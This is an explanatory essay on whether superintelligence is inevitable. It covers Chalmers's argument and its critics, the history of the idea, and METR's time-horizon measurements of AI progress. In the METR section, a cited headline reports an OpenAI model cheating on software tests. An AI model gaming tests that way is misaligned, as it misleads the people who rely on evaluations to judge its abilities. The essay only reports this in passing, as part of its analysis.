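# Is Superintelligence Inevitable? How to Assess Long-Run Claims About AI

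## What does it mean to call superintelligence inevitable?

Superintelligence is a hypothetical kind of artificial intelligence (AI) that would greatly exceed the best humans in virtually all cognitive work, from proving theorems to planning a business. Scientists have speculated about it since at least the 1950s, and by 2026 the subject had reached company strategy and the US Congress. Many people who disagree about almost everything else in the debate agree that superintelligence is inevitable. On this view, machines will surpass human intelligence whatever anyone does, and automation will then transform the economy. Some economists, philosophers and AI researchers dispute both predictions. Much of the disagreement arises because people use "inevitable" for several claims that need quite different evidence.

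### Superintelligence, AGI and exponential growth

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the term familiar, offered a preliminary definition of superintelligence, which he admitted was vague, as intellects that greatly outperform the best human minds across many general domains. Wilks (2019) points out in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* that the word "many" matters because computers have long beaten people in narrow domains such as arithmetic and chess. Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* quotes Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, as using a stricter definition: AI that surpasses human intelligence "in every way". A machine that outperformed every scientist and lawyer but was worse than people at telling jokes would meet only Bostrom's definition. *Beyond Human Intelligence* adds that there is no universally agreed technical threshold.

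Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar than superintelligence. It means AI that matches humans across a wide range of cognitive tasks, but definitions differ on how wide. *Making AI Inevitable*, by the political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025), requires only human-level performance or better across "a range of different tasks". Outlook India's definition requires it across most cognitive tasks. *The Problem* (2024), a position statement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns of catastrophe from advanced AI, describes the leading companies' goal as AI that can do anything a human can do. A system that writes good software and drafts contracts but cannot run a six-month project might meet Fisher and Severini's definition, but would certainly fall short of the goal MIRI describes. So nobody can check a claim like "AGI by 2030" until the speaker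 specifies what the AI must be able to do.

Most predictions about when either will arrive rely on extrapolation, which means extending a pattern in past data to times, or to levels of a quantity, outside those data. The pattern is usually exponential growth, in which a quantity multiplies by the same factor over equal periods, so its doubling time is constant. A quantity that starts at N₀ and has a doubling time D reaches N₀ × 2^(t/D) after a time t.

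Small differences in the doubling time D lead to large differences in growth. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), the philosopher Dan Williams writes that the length of software task AI systems can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and every three to four months since 2024. Over five years, a quantity grows about 380-fold if it doubles every seven months and about 33,000-fold if it doubles every four. The formula can't establish that the doubling will continue for those five years, so anyone who extrapolates has to assume it will and defend that assumption.

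### Four claims in one word

A person who calls superintelligence inevitable may mean any of the following.

- Possible: a machine that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive work can exist.
- Eventual: somebody will build one at some point, if research continues.
- Dated: somebody will build one by a stated year.
- Unpreventable: nobody can stop it, whatever companies, voters or governments decide.

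The claims involved in calling superintelligence inevitable need different kinds of support. Physics, biology and the philosophy of mind bear on whether it is possible. Predicting when it will arrive requires measured trends and some reason to expect them to continue. Whether people could prevent it is a question about politics, money and international relations, and even a perfect theory of intelligence would not answer it.

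People often hold one of these claims without the others. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, told an audience at the University of Toronto that "the day will come" when AI does everything people can do, as quoted in TechRadar's *Quote of the day by ex-OpenAI chief scientist*. He predicts that this will happen eventually but gives no date, and his words describe AI matching humans, not surpassing them. MIRI's staff do give a time frame, writing that they would be "moderately surprised" if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away. But they also write of what follows "if" people develop it this decade, which allows that people may decide not to.

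If nobody can prevent superintelligence, then somebody will build it, and if somebody will build it, it must be possible. Neither inference holds in reverse, but people often treat arguments for the weaker claims as arguments for the stronger ones, as in this sentence: "The brain is only a physical object, so machines will one day outthink us, and there is no point in trying to stop them." The opening clause is a reason to think that superintelligence is possible, but not that anyone will pay for the research, let alone that a government that wanted to forbid the research would fail.

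The claim that superintelligence will eventually come if research continues is compatible with people stopping the research. To conclude that nobody can prevent it, one must also show that research will continue under every policy people might realistically adopt. That is a large extra assumption about human behaviour, and probably the one people most often leave unstated when they call superintelligence inevitable.

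### Inevitable within how many years?

*On Inevitability* (Borretti, 2026) argues that calling something inevitable without giving a date is a claim about the whole future of humanity, and over so long a period almost anything will happen. Human extinction is inevitable in this sense, if only because of thermodynamics. Borretti objects to using such claims to justify what we do now, as when someone argues that we should build superintelligence today because machines will probably be the dominant intelligence a million years from now. Borretti compares this to reasoning that because I will die someday, I may as well die now.

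A little arithmetic shows how weak the undated claim is. Suppose the chance of somebody building superintelligence is 1% every year. The chance that it happens within n years is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 10% after ten years, 40% after fifty and 99% after five hundred. Someone who believed this could call superintelligence almost certain in the long run and still bet against seeing it in the next fifty years. Even the long-run certainty depends on the yearly chance never dropping to zero, as it would under a lasting ban or after the collapse of industrial civilisation, so "almost anything will happen" is slightly too strong.

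Borretti's remedy is to replace "inevitable" with "n-inevitable", where n is a number of years. A believer might say that AGI is 5-inevitable and superintelligence is 10-inevitable. A claim with a small n is bold, but as n grows the claim becomes safer and tells people less about what to do now. Borretti thinks both of the believer's numbers are wrong, mainly because few companies can push the frontier of AI, and they can do so only by spending hundreds of billions of dollars.

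Borretti's term "10-inevitable" means that superintelligence will arrive within ten years under any course of action open to people. This is a stronger claim than "Superintelligence is 90% likely by 2036," a forecast based on guesses about what people will probably do. Somebody could accept the forecast and reject the inevitability because they think people are likely to press ahead but could stop if they chose. The number sets a time limit, but anyone who uses the term still has to specify which people and which choices "whatever anyone does" covers.

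### How the idea took shape

Borretti traces the observation that machines improve faster than people to the English writer Samuel Butler in 1863. Fisher and Severini recount how the American historian Henry Adams turned a similar idea into a calculation early in the twentieth century. Adams started from the rate at which coal extraction doubled, inferred a "Law of Acceleration" for technology in general, and then extended the law to human thought. He concluded that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. This is a useful early example of extrapolation because Adams applied a pattern in coal extraction to a different quantity and projected it more than a century ahead.

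Alan Turing, the British pioneer of computing, was more careful in 1951. In the passage that Wilks quotes, Turing warned that "if a machine can think, it might think more intelligently than we do". He claimed only that this was possible, and only if machines can think. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good named the hypothetical machine the "ultraintelligent machine". He also proposed a mechanism, in which a machine clever enough to improve itself would get better at improving itself.

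The claim that superintelligence is inevitable came later. Fisher and Severini credit the first published version to Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction author. In 1983 Vinge wrote of a coming "singularity", a term borrowed from mathematics and physics for the point at which accelerating technological progress becomes nearly vertical. He was less sure how it would happen than that it would, and wrote that the technical process could not yet be predicted and was "not important". In a 1993 paper for NASA, he named three forces that would bring it about: the steady acceleration of technology, an explosion of machine intelligence, and the human desire for competitive advantage. The appeal to competition was new, and it turned his prediction that superintelligence would come into a claim that people could not hold it back.

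Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who later worked at Google, predicted in 2005 that the singularity, by which he means the merging of human and machine intelligence, would arrive in the mid-2040s. He argued that although each single technology levels off, its successors keep the overall trend exponential. He traced this trend back to the first chemical structures after the Big Bang and called the outcome our "destiny". Critics have often accused him of presenting a religious argument as science, and the cosmic scale of his claim makes that accusation understandable.

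Bostrom made a more modest claim in 2009. He said the transformation would happen if current trends continued and superintelligence proved technically feasible, and he thought both conditions likely but neither guaranteed. Fisher and Severini call this probabilistic view "weak transformationalism" and the view of Vinge and Kurzweil "strong". They doubt that the weak view is as independent of the strong one as it looks. Bostrom's 2014 estimate of human-level machine intelligence by mid-century relied on surveys of experts, and about 68% of the respondents came from conferences that the surveys' creators had run. People who attend such conferences have probably already absorbed the ideas of Vinge and Kurzweil. This is some reason to doubt the surveys, but not the two conditions, which depend on other evidence.

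### Who says so now, and who denies it

In November 2026 the economist Noah Smith stated the case for inevitability bluntly in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, writing, "If an intelligence explosion is possible, it's going to happen". By an intelligence explosion he means AI improving itself so strongly that progress keeps accelerating. The possibility of an explosion doesn't by itself make it unpreventable, but Smith also argues that slowing AI progress by half would only delay it from 2032 to 2037, or from 2028 to 2030, and that only a complete halt would prevent it. He quotes Vinge's argument that competition makes a halt impossible. Smith himself thinks that frightened governments could manage a slowdown, but not a halt. His claim of inevitability therefore depends on a judgement about governments and companies, and he gives little reason to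 accept that judgement to readers who have more confidence in their ability to stop.

On the other side, Borretti ends by contrasting the sunrise and the orbits of the planets, which are inevitable, with human action, which is not. Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, now takes this view from inside the industry. He announced in the same November that superintelligence "is arriving" and, according to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, also called it "lazy" to treat superintelligence as inevitable. These statements are consistent, because something can be on its way and still be preventable. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes Yassamin Ansari, a member of Congress, who responded to Wang by calling for a ban on superintelligence, which would make no sense if nobody could prevent it.

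Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has used language that fits both camps. In 2021 he described the future that technology would bring as "unstoppable", in an essay that Fisher and Severini cite. In July 2026 he said on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity". Two University of Sydney academics reject that claim in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI* (Riemer and Peter, 2026). Then on 30 November he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it and lose human control. They proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed people, and prove their safeguards before passing each limit, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

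A company's stated preference is weak evidence of what it will do, and the proposal did not specify who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI also argued that companies must share the same rules so that cautious ones are not left behind, which concedes much of Vinge's argument. Still, a leading developer now describes not building superintelligence as an option.

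The belief may also help make itself true. Fisher and Severini argue that if AGI does become inevitable, this will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was and raced to build it. If they are right, the inevitability of AGI, unlike the orbit of a planet, depends on what people believe about it, so a confident statement that AGI is inevitable cannot be a neutral report.

### Capability is one claim, economic disruption another

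Popular versions of the argument tend to end with superintelligence changing work, wages and growth beyond recognition. Williams separates three predictions that proponents usually hold together: that AI will soon automate AI research, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world very soon afterwards. He also separates the direction of each prediction from its speed and scale. He thinks the best sceptical arguments count only against speed and scale. Someone could accept that AI will surpass people and still expect the economic effects to take decades.

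Superintelligence could conceivably arrive without rapid disruption because an economy needs more than thinking. Wilks gives the example of a person with a superfast mind who still turns the pages of a telephone directory at the speed of ordinary hands. Similarly, a machine might design a new drug in an afternoon, but the trials and the factory might still take years. Smith is certain about the intelligence explosion but admits in Noahpinion that he does not know what it would mean for the economy. He notes that technologies such as electric power typically do little until they cross a threshold of usefulness, then raise productivity quickly in one place, where the effect is soon over.

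Disruption without superintelligence is even easier to imagine. A program that handles insurance claims about as well as an average clerk, at a tenth of the cost, could put many clerks out of work without exceeding the best humans at anything. Fisher and Severini observe that most economists treat AI as a general-purpose technology, one that can spread through the whole economy, and study its effects on wages, inequality and productivity without reference to an intelligence explosion. The economists' estimates could prove right even if superintelligence never arrived, and proof that it was coming would not be enough to predict how long an insurance clerk's job will last.

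## Must machines eventually surpass human intelligence?

The best-known argument that machines will surpass people starts from the idea that the brain is a physical system, adds that people can usually improve on the methods they invent, and concludes that superintelligence will come unless something stops it. It does not rely on trends in past progress. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set out the argument premise by premise so that critics could identify exactly which step they reject. The argument makes a strong case that superintelligence is possible and a weaker, conditional case that somebody will eventually build it, but it is almost no help in predicting when.

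### The argument in three steps

Chalmers defines three levels of machine intelligence. Human-level AI is at least as intelligent as an average person. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. Superintelligence is as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse, which is a higher bar than Bostrom's.

1. Absent defeaters, people will build human-level AI before long.
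2. Once human-level AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. Once AI+ exists, superintelligence will follow soon after, absent defeaters.

Chalmers concludes that, absent defeaters, there will be superintelligence before too long. In his argument, "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. His examples are disasters, a lack of interest and deliberate prevention.

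The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it must reject a premise. The technology writer Kevin Kelly challenges several in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published in The Technium. He thinks people who expect superhuman AI soon make five assumptions without evidence: that AI is already getting smarter than us at an exponential rate, that we will give it a general-purpose intelligence like our own, that we can make human intelligence in silicon, that intelligence can grow without limit, and that an exploding superintelligence could solve most of our problems. Kelly allows that any of these might turn out to be true. Chalmers's argument depends on some of these assumptions much less than Kelly supposes.

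### Can a machine match the brain?

Chalmers's first reason for expecting human-level AI is that people could in principle copy the brain. Every organ, including the brain, appears to be a machine, meaning a system whose parts interact according to laws. People will eventually be able to emulate the brain, which means simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce roughly how a person behaves. Such an emulation would be human-level AI.

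J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal systems in mathematics, that people are more sophisticated than any machine. Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose argued that no computer could emulate human thought. Chalmers rejects their arguments but also points out that his own argument doesn't depend on computers being able to do this. Penrose, for instance, thinks that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm captures. If he is right, engineers could try to build a device that uses the same processes, which would still be artificial.

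John Searle and Ned Block objected instead that an emulation might behave intelligently without having a mind. Chalmers sets this aside by measuring intelligence only by behaviour. This seems fair here, since a machine that made better discoveries than every living chemist would transform chemistry whether or not it understood anything. The remaining objection is that something non-physical affects how the brain works and that no machine could reproduce its role. Chalmers has some sympathy for the view that consciousness is non-physical, but he finds little evidence that it affects behaviour in a way nobody could emulate. He doesn't consider the matter entirely settled.

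The claim that people will be able to emulate a brain within centuries is easier to doubt than the claim that the brain is a machine. Kelly points out that all computers are equivalent only if they have unlimited memory and time, which no real computer has. He infers that very human-like thought can run at a useful speed only on something very like human tissue, and that making a human would be cheaper than building such a machine.

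This is a good reason to doubt that brain emulation will be practical. However, a machine can outperform people without thinking as they do. Kelly's own example of flight illustrates this. Engineers took inspiration from birds but succeeded with a propeller and a fixed wing, which no animal has. Chalmers lists routes to human-level AI besides emulation, including machine learning, in which a system acquires its abilities from data or experience. Developers of today's leading AI systems took this route.

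Chalmers's second reason is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. A critic can reply that evolution may have needed an enormously complex history or extraordinary luck. Even if intelligent life evolved on only one planet in a trillion, the inhabitants of that planet would see that evolution had succeeded there, and might wrongly conclude that intelligence is easy to produce. Our existence therefore proves that an unguided process can produce human intelligence, but it is poor evidence of how difficult this is. Chalmers claims only that evolution makes an initial case for his first premise, and he admits that every path to AI had proved surprisingly difficult by the time he wrote.

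### Would progress stop at the human level?

The second premise depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but it isn't obviously extendible. Chalmers points out that getting better at reproducing would not give us more intelligent children. Brain emulation isn't clearly extendible either, because beyond a certain point a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent. Machine learning probably is extendible, because developers who reached human-level AI this way could improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer.

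An opponent of this step might claim that people are already about as intelligent as anything can be, or that higher intelligence is possible but our ability to create it runs out just when machines match us. Neither claim is contradictory, but both require the limit to fall, by coincidence, very near the level humans have reached.

The history of the brain makes that coincidence harder to believe. Natural selection favours animals that leave more offspring, which doesn't require abilities such as proving theorems. A human brain must fit through the birth canal and run on roughly 20 watts, and its cells signal at most a few hundred times a second, whereas transistors switch billions of times a second. Evolution also works by small changes, and the animal must be able to survive after each one. A designer can abandon a working system and try something quite different, which Chalmers calls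 "hill-leaping". He concludes that it would be surprising if evolution had recently come close to an upper limit on intelligence.

The brain, however, uses very little energy by the standards of current computers, so evolution is a poor designer only if one ignores energy use. A machine free of the brain's limits could have a thousand times its power supply, but it might need most of that just to match the brain's performance. The comparison with evolution supports the claim that minds better than ours are possible, but it is little help in estimating how much energy they would need.

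Speed also helps less than it seems to. The computer scientist Toby Walsh, adapting an idea of Vinge's, observes that a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess. Chalmers agrees that speed is not intelligence, and he excludes gains in speed alone from his definition of progress. But the second premise starts with a machine that already matches people, so the dog is a misleading comparison here. A mathematician who could do a century of work each year would probably prove more theorems than any rival, even if her thoughts were no deeper than theirs. If we judge superintelligence by the work it does, as most definitions do, speed would account for part of the gap between people and a superintelligent machine, but probably not for a gap as large as the one between a mouse and a person.

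Kelly argues that reason is probably finite because no known physical quantity is infinite, and he asks why the limit could not be us. Chalmers accepts that physics limits intelligence, but his argument requires only enough room above the human level. Kelly's own examples suggest that there is room. He notes that squirrels remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years and that search engines store every word on billions of web pages. People are therefore clearly not at the maximum in memory, and Kelly gives no reason to think that they are at the maximum in anything else.

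The step from AI+ to superintelligence is more demanding. It relies on Good's mechanism, in which machines design better machines. This works only if each gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis and considers it the most important assumption in his case for the third premise.

How far machines surpass people depends on whether the gains from each generation hold steady or shrink. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence after n generations is 1.1ⁿ times its starting level, which passes a hundredfold increase at the 49th generation. Chalmers also considers gains that shrink from 10% to 5% to 2.5%. If the gains keep halving, the total gain never exceeds about 21%, however many generations follow. Machines would then surpass people without ever becoming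 superintelligent in Chalmers's sense.

Chalmers finds the proportionality thesis somewhat plausible. He gives the example of Turing, whose greater design ability let him design a computer when an average person would have designed nothing important. One man's success is weak evidence for a law about machines, and the philosopher David Thorstad has since made a much fuller case against the thesis, based on diminishing returns. If the thesis is false, the reason to expect rapid improvement is gone, but superintelligence is still possible, because machines might keep improving as people work on them, as they have so far.

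### Is intelligence one quantity?

All of this assumes that it makes sense to call one mind more intelligent than another, which many critics deny. Kelly argues that ranking minds by intelligence repeats the old mistake of ranking species by how evolved they are, when all living species are equally evolved. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence, because each is good at different things. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is meaningless. In *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*, an interview with Arnold (2026), the philosopher Tim Crane also denies that such a scale exists.

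The psychologist Steven Pinker and the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander argued publicly over the same point in the autumn of 2026. Pinker had been sceptical of AI catastrophe since his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, as he recounts in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). When Alexander challenged him to a live debate, Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), calling such contests a spectator sport, and gave his arguments in writing instead. He argued that people who fear AI treat intelligence as an amount of power that rises from animals to dull humans to smart humans to machines. Pinker thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism, "good at solving some problems but not others".

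In his reply, Alexander points out that GPT-6, a recent OpenAI model, is more intelligent than its 2020 predecessor, GPT-3, in any ordinary sense of the word. He expects later models to keep getting more intelligent until they surpass people. He also argues that intelligence behaves like a single quantity more often than Pinker allows. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which psychologists summarise with a general factor called *g*. Alexander cites studies that found similar patterns in rats, primates and birds. He also cites work by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, who found that one factor explains about 80% of the variation in AI models' scores on tests ranging from grammar to software engineering.

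The figure of 80% is good evidence that AI models have improved across many tasks together. It is weaker evidence about the nature of intelligence, because a model trained with more data and computing power will probably do better at most things, much as richer countries tend to have both better roads and better hospitals. A factor that ranks AI models against each other also doesn't show where people belong on the same scale. The remaining 20% could matter too, if it includes abilities that a machine would need to replace a scientist or a manager.

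Alexander's other reply is a parody, *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, in which Garfinkel and colleagues (2017) pretend to prove that no machine could ever be larger than a person. They argue that some people are tall and thin and others are short and fat, so size is not a single quantity and "larger than a human" means nothing. The joke works because a cruise ship is plainly larger than a person. It is larger in every dimension, so nobody has to decide how much extra width makes up for less height.

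The same reasoning lets us define superintelligence without a single scale of intelligence. A machine is superintelligent if it far exceeds the best human performance at virtually every kind of cognitive work. We can check this by comparing the machine with people at each kind of work separately, such as proving theorems or drafting contracts, without combining the results into a total. Today's systems are ahead of people at some tasks and behind at others, so Kelly is right that the question of which is smarter overall has no clear answer yet, but his argument gives no reason why this must remain so.

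Kelly also argues, on the task-by-task version, that engineers can't optimise everything at once, so a mind built to do everything will do each thing worse than a specialist. He notes that two centuries after the industrial revolution, no one machine beats an average person at everything that person does physically. This does limit a single design with fixed resources. But a machine with far more memory and energy than a brain could make many compromises and still outperform people. It could also consist of many specialised systems, with another program that passes each job to the right one. Kelly grants that machines as a class outdo an individual's physical achievements, and for most purposes a class of AI systems that outdid people at virtually all cognitive work would be superintelligence.

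Alexander concedes that current AI is better than people at many things and worse at others, but expects it to surpass them even where it is weakest as it keeps improving. That follows only if its weakest abilities keep improving too, because gains elsewhere would not make up for an ability that levelled off below the human level. Surpassing people task by task is easier to define than surpassing them on a single scale, but harder to achieve, because a machine has to outperform people at nearly every task.

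People who extrapolate a graph of intelligence need a scale. *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* gives two examples. Sam Altman has written that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, compared successive models to a preschooler, an elementary-school pupil and a smart high-school student. Both assume a scale on which equal steps are equal amounts of intelligence. Muehlhauser (2012) tries to supply such a measure by defining intelligence as an agent's capacity to achieve its preferences efficiently across many domains. Even this definition yields a single number only after someone decides how much each domain should count.

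### How many dimensions does it have?

Chalmers anticipated the objection to a single scale and offered a version of his argument that doesn't use the word "intelligence". It relies on two abilities, G and H. G must be self-amplifying, meaning that a system with more of G can build systems with proportionately more of G again. Programming is a plausible candidate. H is an ability that people care about, such as doing science, and a large enough increase in G must always bring some increase in H. If both conditions hold, and people can build a system with more of G than they have, then G will explode and H will increase too.

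Chalmers calls the second condition a matter of correlation and treats it as an open question. He finds the correlation more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy. He adds that G need not improve H directly, because a brilliant programmer who is bad at chemistry might still write a program that is good at it.

Whether the condition holds depends on how many dimensions intelligence has. If it has few, a system that became extremely good at mathematics and programming would also have learned how to learn, and could pick up law or logistics quickly. If it has many, developers would have to work on each field separately, with its own data and its own ways of checking answers. Progress has been fastest in mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check whether an answer is right, so it is a poor guide to progress in work where nobody can tell for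 months whether a decision was good.

Alexander's evidence of a general factor favours fewer dimensions, at least among the tasks that tests cover. But superintelligence would still be possible if there were many dimensions, because machines could surpass the human level in a thousand separate abilities, one after another. The process would be slower and more expensive, and a machine could far surpass every mathematician decades before it surpassed a good hospital administrator.

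### What thinking alone cannot supply

Pinker also argues that every intelligent system is limited by what it knows about the world, and that it can get this knowledge only by observation and experiment. Kelly makes the same argument against "thinkism", his name for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. He says that no machine could work out how cells age by reading the existing papers and thinking about them, because the papers don't contain enough data.

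Sebastian Benthall turned this idea into a mathematical argument in *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017). He represents a reasoning machine by Bayes' rule, the formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence. For two rival hypotheses A and B and some data D, the rule is

P(A|D) / P(B|D) = [P(D|A) / P(D|B)] × [P(A) / P(B)].

The left side is how many times as probable A is as B after the machine has seen the data. The machine calculates it by multiplying how many times as probable A was as B beforehand by how many times as probable the data are under A as under B. A machine that modifies itself can calculate these quantities faster or more accurately. Once it has calculated them correctly, more thinking about the same data will not improve its prediction.

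Suppose, for example, that a coin lands heads six times in ten tosses, and the machine has to determine whether the coin is fair or lands heads 60% of the time. The data favour the second hypothesis by a factor of only about 1.2, and a superintelligence would calculate the same factor as a student with a calculator. If the coin lands heads 600 times in a thousand tosses, the factor rises above 500 million. To distinguish the hypotheses with confidence, the machine needs more tosses, which it can't get by redesigning itself.

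Benthall concludes that self-modification alone can improve a machine's predictions only so far, and that this limit is important. This is evidence against stories in which an isolated computer becomes all-knowing within days, but much weaker evidence against machines surpassing people. People face the same limit and are far from it in most fields. Two doctors, for example, can differ greatly in what they notice on the same scan. A machine could also run experiments or ask people to run them, and in mathematics it would need hardly any new observations. The shortage of data does affect the speed of progress, because many experiments take as long for a machine as for a person.

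### What "absent defeaters" concedes

Chalmers adds "absent defeaters" to every premise, and some critics think this makes the argument empty. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who heard Chalmers present it as a talk, complained on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies that the phrase excludes anything that might prevent superintelligence. If so, Chalmers would be saying only that superintelligence will come unless something prevents it.

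In the published paper, Chalmers avoids this by counting as defeaters only cases in which people or machines have the ability to create more intelligent systems but don't use it. A ceiling on intelligence just above the human level, or returns that diminish too quickly, would instead make a premise false. Chalmers admits that a shortage of resources could fall into either category, but the restricted claim is still far from trivial.

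Chalmers's argument also leaves open the possibility that people could prevent superintelligence, because he counts prevention among the defeaters he sets aside. Someone who believes superintelligence is inevitable would need to rule that possibility out. Prinz (2013) concludes that Chalmers's argument makes superintelligence "likely, but not quite inevitable", and adds that its likelihood depends on how likely the defeaters are. Chalmers considers lack of motivation or active prevention the most likely reason an intelligence explosion might not happen. He says that considerations internal to AI can't exclude such defeaters, and that one would have to argue about their likelihood on other grounds.

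One such ground came up when Chalmers discussed the subject with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy. They agreed that the American government would not try to prevent human-level AI, because another country would then be more likely to build it first. Someone could accept all of Chalmers's claims about brains and algorithms and still disagree with this prediction about governments.

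### Why the argument gives no date

Chalmers chose the phrase "within centuries" in the first premise because it seemed cautious and still interesting, and he did not derive it from anything about brains or evolution. People who accepted much the same reasoning have predicted very different dates. Chalmers reports that Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000 and that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later helped found MIRI, predicted a singularity by 2021 in an essay he no longer endorses. In 2010, Chalmers wrote that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades but thought it more likely than not before 2100.

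The dates differ so much because the premises don't specify how fast machines will improve. The brain was a physical system in Butler's day and will still be one in 2200. Extendible methods can improve by 1% a year or by 1% a day. Predicting a year also requires estimates of how fast machines are improving and how far they still have to go in each kind of work, as well as a reason to think the improvement will continue that long.

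Alexander adds something of this kind when he points to the progress from GPT-2 to GPT-6 and expects the same process to produce GPT-7, 8 and 9. He accepts that the improvement will level off eventually, but says that nobody has a compelling argument for placing the ceiling at any particular point, including just below the human level. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that machines will never surpass people, but it doesn't help us judge whether they will do so in 2030 or 2130, because if we don't know where the ceiling is, we also don't know how long progress will continue at its present rate.

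## What do the measured trends in AI show, and what sustains them?

People who estimate how fast AI is improving mostly rely on two series of measurements. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit, estimates how long a task AI models can complete. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines scores from many tests into one index. By both measures, AI has improved faster since 2024 than before. But the measurements mostly cover work that a computer can mark. Developers have also paid for the gains by raising their spending at a rate they can't keep up for many more years.

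### How METR measures a time horizon

Researchers test AI with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks. Models soon get nearly everything right on most benchmarks, and researchers then need a harder test, whose scores can't be compared with the old ones. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains how METR avoided this problem by putting easy and hard tasks on one scale, the time each takes a skilled person. The easiest tasks in the original study were 66 small pieces of software work that take between one and 30 seconds. The hardest came from a set of research problems on which most experts can make some progress in eight hours.

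*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the method of measuring a model's 50% time horizon, which is the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure.

1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt each task as quickly as they can. The length of the task is the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that one very slow person can't distort much. Where METR has no reliable timing, it uses an expert's estimate.
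2. An AI agent, meaning a model equipped with software tools, attempts every task six times. A program scores the results, and reviewers check runs that look suspicious.
3. METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task.
4. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the time horizon.

The curve is p(t) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^k], where p is the predicted chance of success, t is the length of the task in human time, h is the 50% horizon (the task length at which p is one half), and k measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. People use the same family of curves for growth that levels off, but here it describes success against task length, not progress over time.

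The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long the tasks take people, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each. METR looked at how GPT-5, whose horizon it then put at 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

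### From minutes to hours

In January 2026, METR (2026) published new time horizons for models up to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. METR's estimate for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, was 12 hours, according to the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* gives at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart in May.

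| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
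| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 hours | too uncertain to use |

METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against the release date, and the slope gives the doubling time. In the January figures, the horizon doubled every 196 days from 2019 onward, every 131 days from 2023 and every 89 days from 2024.

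Some of this acceleration comes from METR's choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for the later GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend steeper. The doubling time since 2024 was 109 days with the old set and 89 days with the larger one. Progress was faster after 2024 with either set, but the exact doubling time depends too much on the choice of tasks to be relied on heavily.

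In March, METR (2026) also corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, so the January values in the table are somewhat too high for the newest models. Because the horizon doubles every few months, even a 20% error moves a model by only five or six weeks along the trend.

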